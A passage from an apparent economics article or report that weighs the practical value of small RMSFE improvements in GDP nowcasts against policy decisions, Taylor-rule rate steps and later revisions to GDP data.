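If a new model lowered the RMSFE from 0.4 to 0.3 percentage points of quarterly growth, that would be an excellent result in most published comparisons. Assuming normally distributed errors and a nowcast of 0.2%, the estimated probability that output is shrinking would fall from 31% to 25%, and a committee would hardly act differently on the two figures. With a nowcast of 0.5%, the probability would fall from 11% to 5%, which could matter more to someone deciding whether to prepare for a recession.

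The Taylor rule, a common rule of thumb for monetary policy, changes the interest rate by half a point for each percentage point that output is above or below its sustainable level. An error of 0.1% in estimated output therefore changes the recommended rate by 0.05 points, a fifth of the usual quarter-point step. An error of about 0.5% would change it by a full step.

Revisions to GDP reduce the gain further. The US growth figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 were later revised by about 0.3 and 0.2 points at quarterly rates. Suppose revisions have a standard deviation of 0.25 points and are unrelated to the models' errors. Measured against the revised figure, the old model's RMSFE is √(0.4² + 0.25²) = 0.47 and the new one's is √(0.3² + 0.25²) = 0.39. The gain is 0.08 points instead of 0.1, and the remaining error is almost five times as large as the gain. On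 this scale, the gap of 0.01 points between the Czech forest and the economists makes no practical difference.

A reduction in RMSFE can still be valuable if it comes from quarters when the committee most needs a good estimate, such as a crash. Over 40 quarters, lowering the RMSFE from 0.4 to 0.3 means reducing the total squared error by 2.8. A model can do this by being slightly more accurate in every quarter, or by missing a single crash by 1.1 points instead of 2.0 and being no better in the other 39 quarters. If the recommended interest rate moves by half a point for each point of output, the second kind of improvement would change the recommendation by 0.45 points in the crash quarter.
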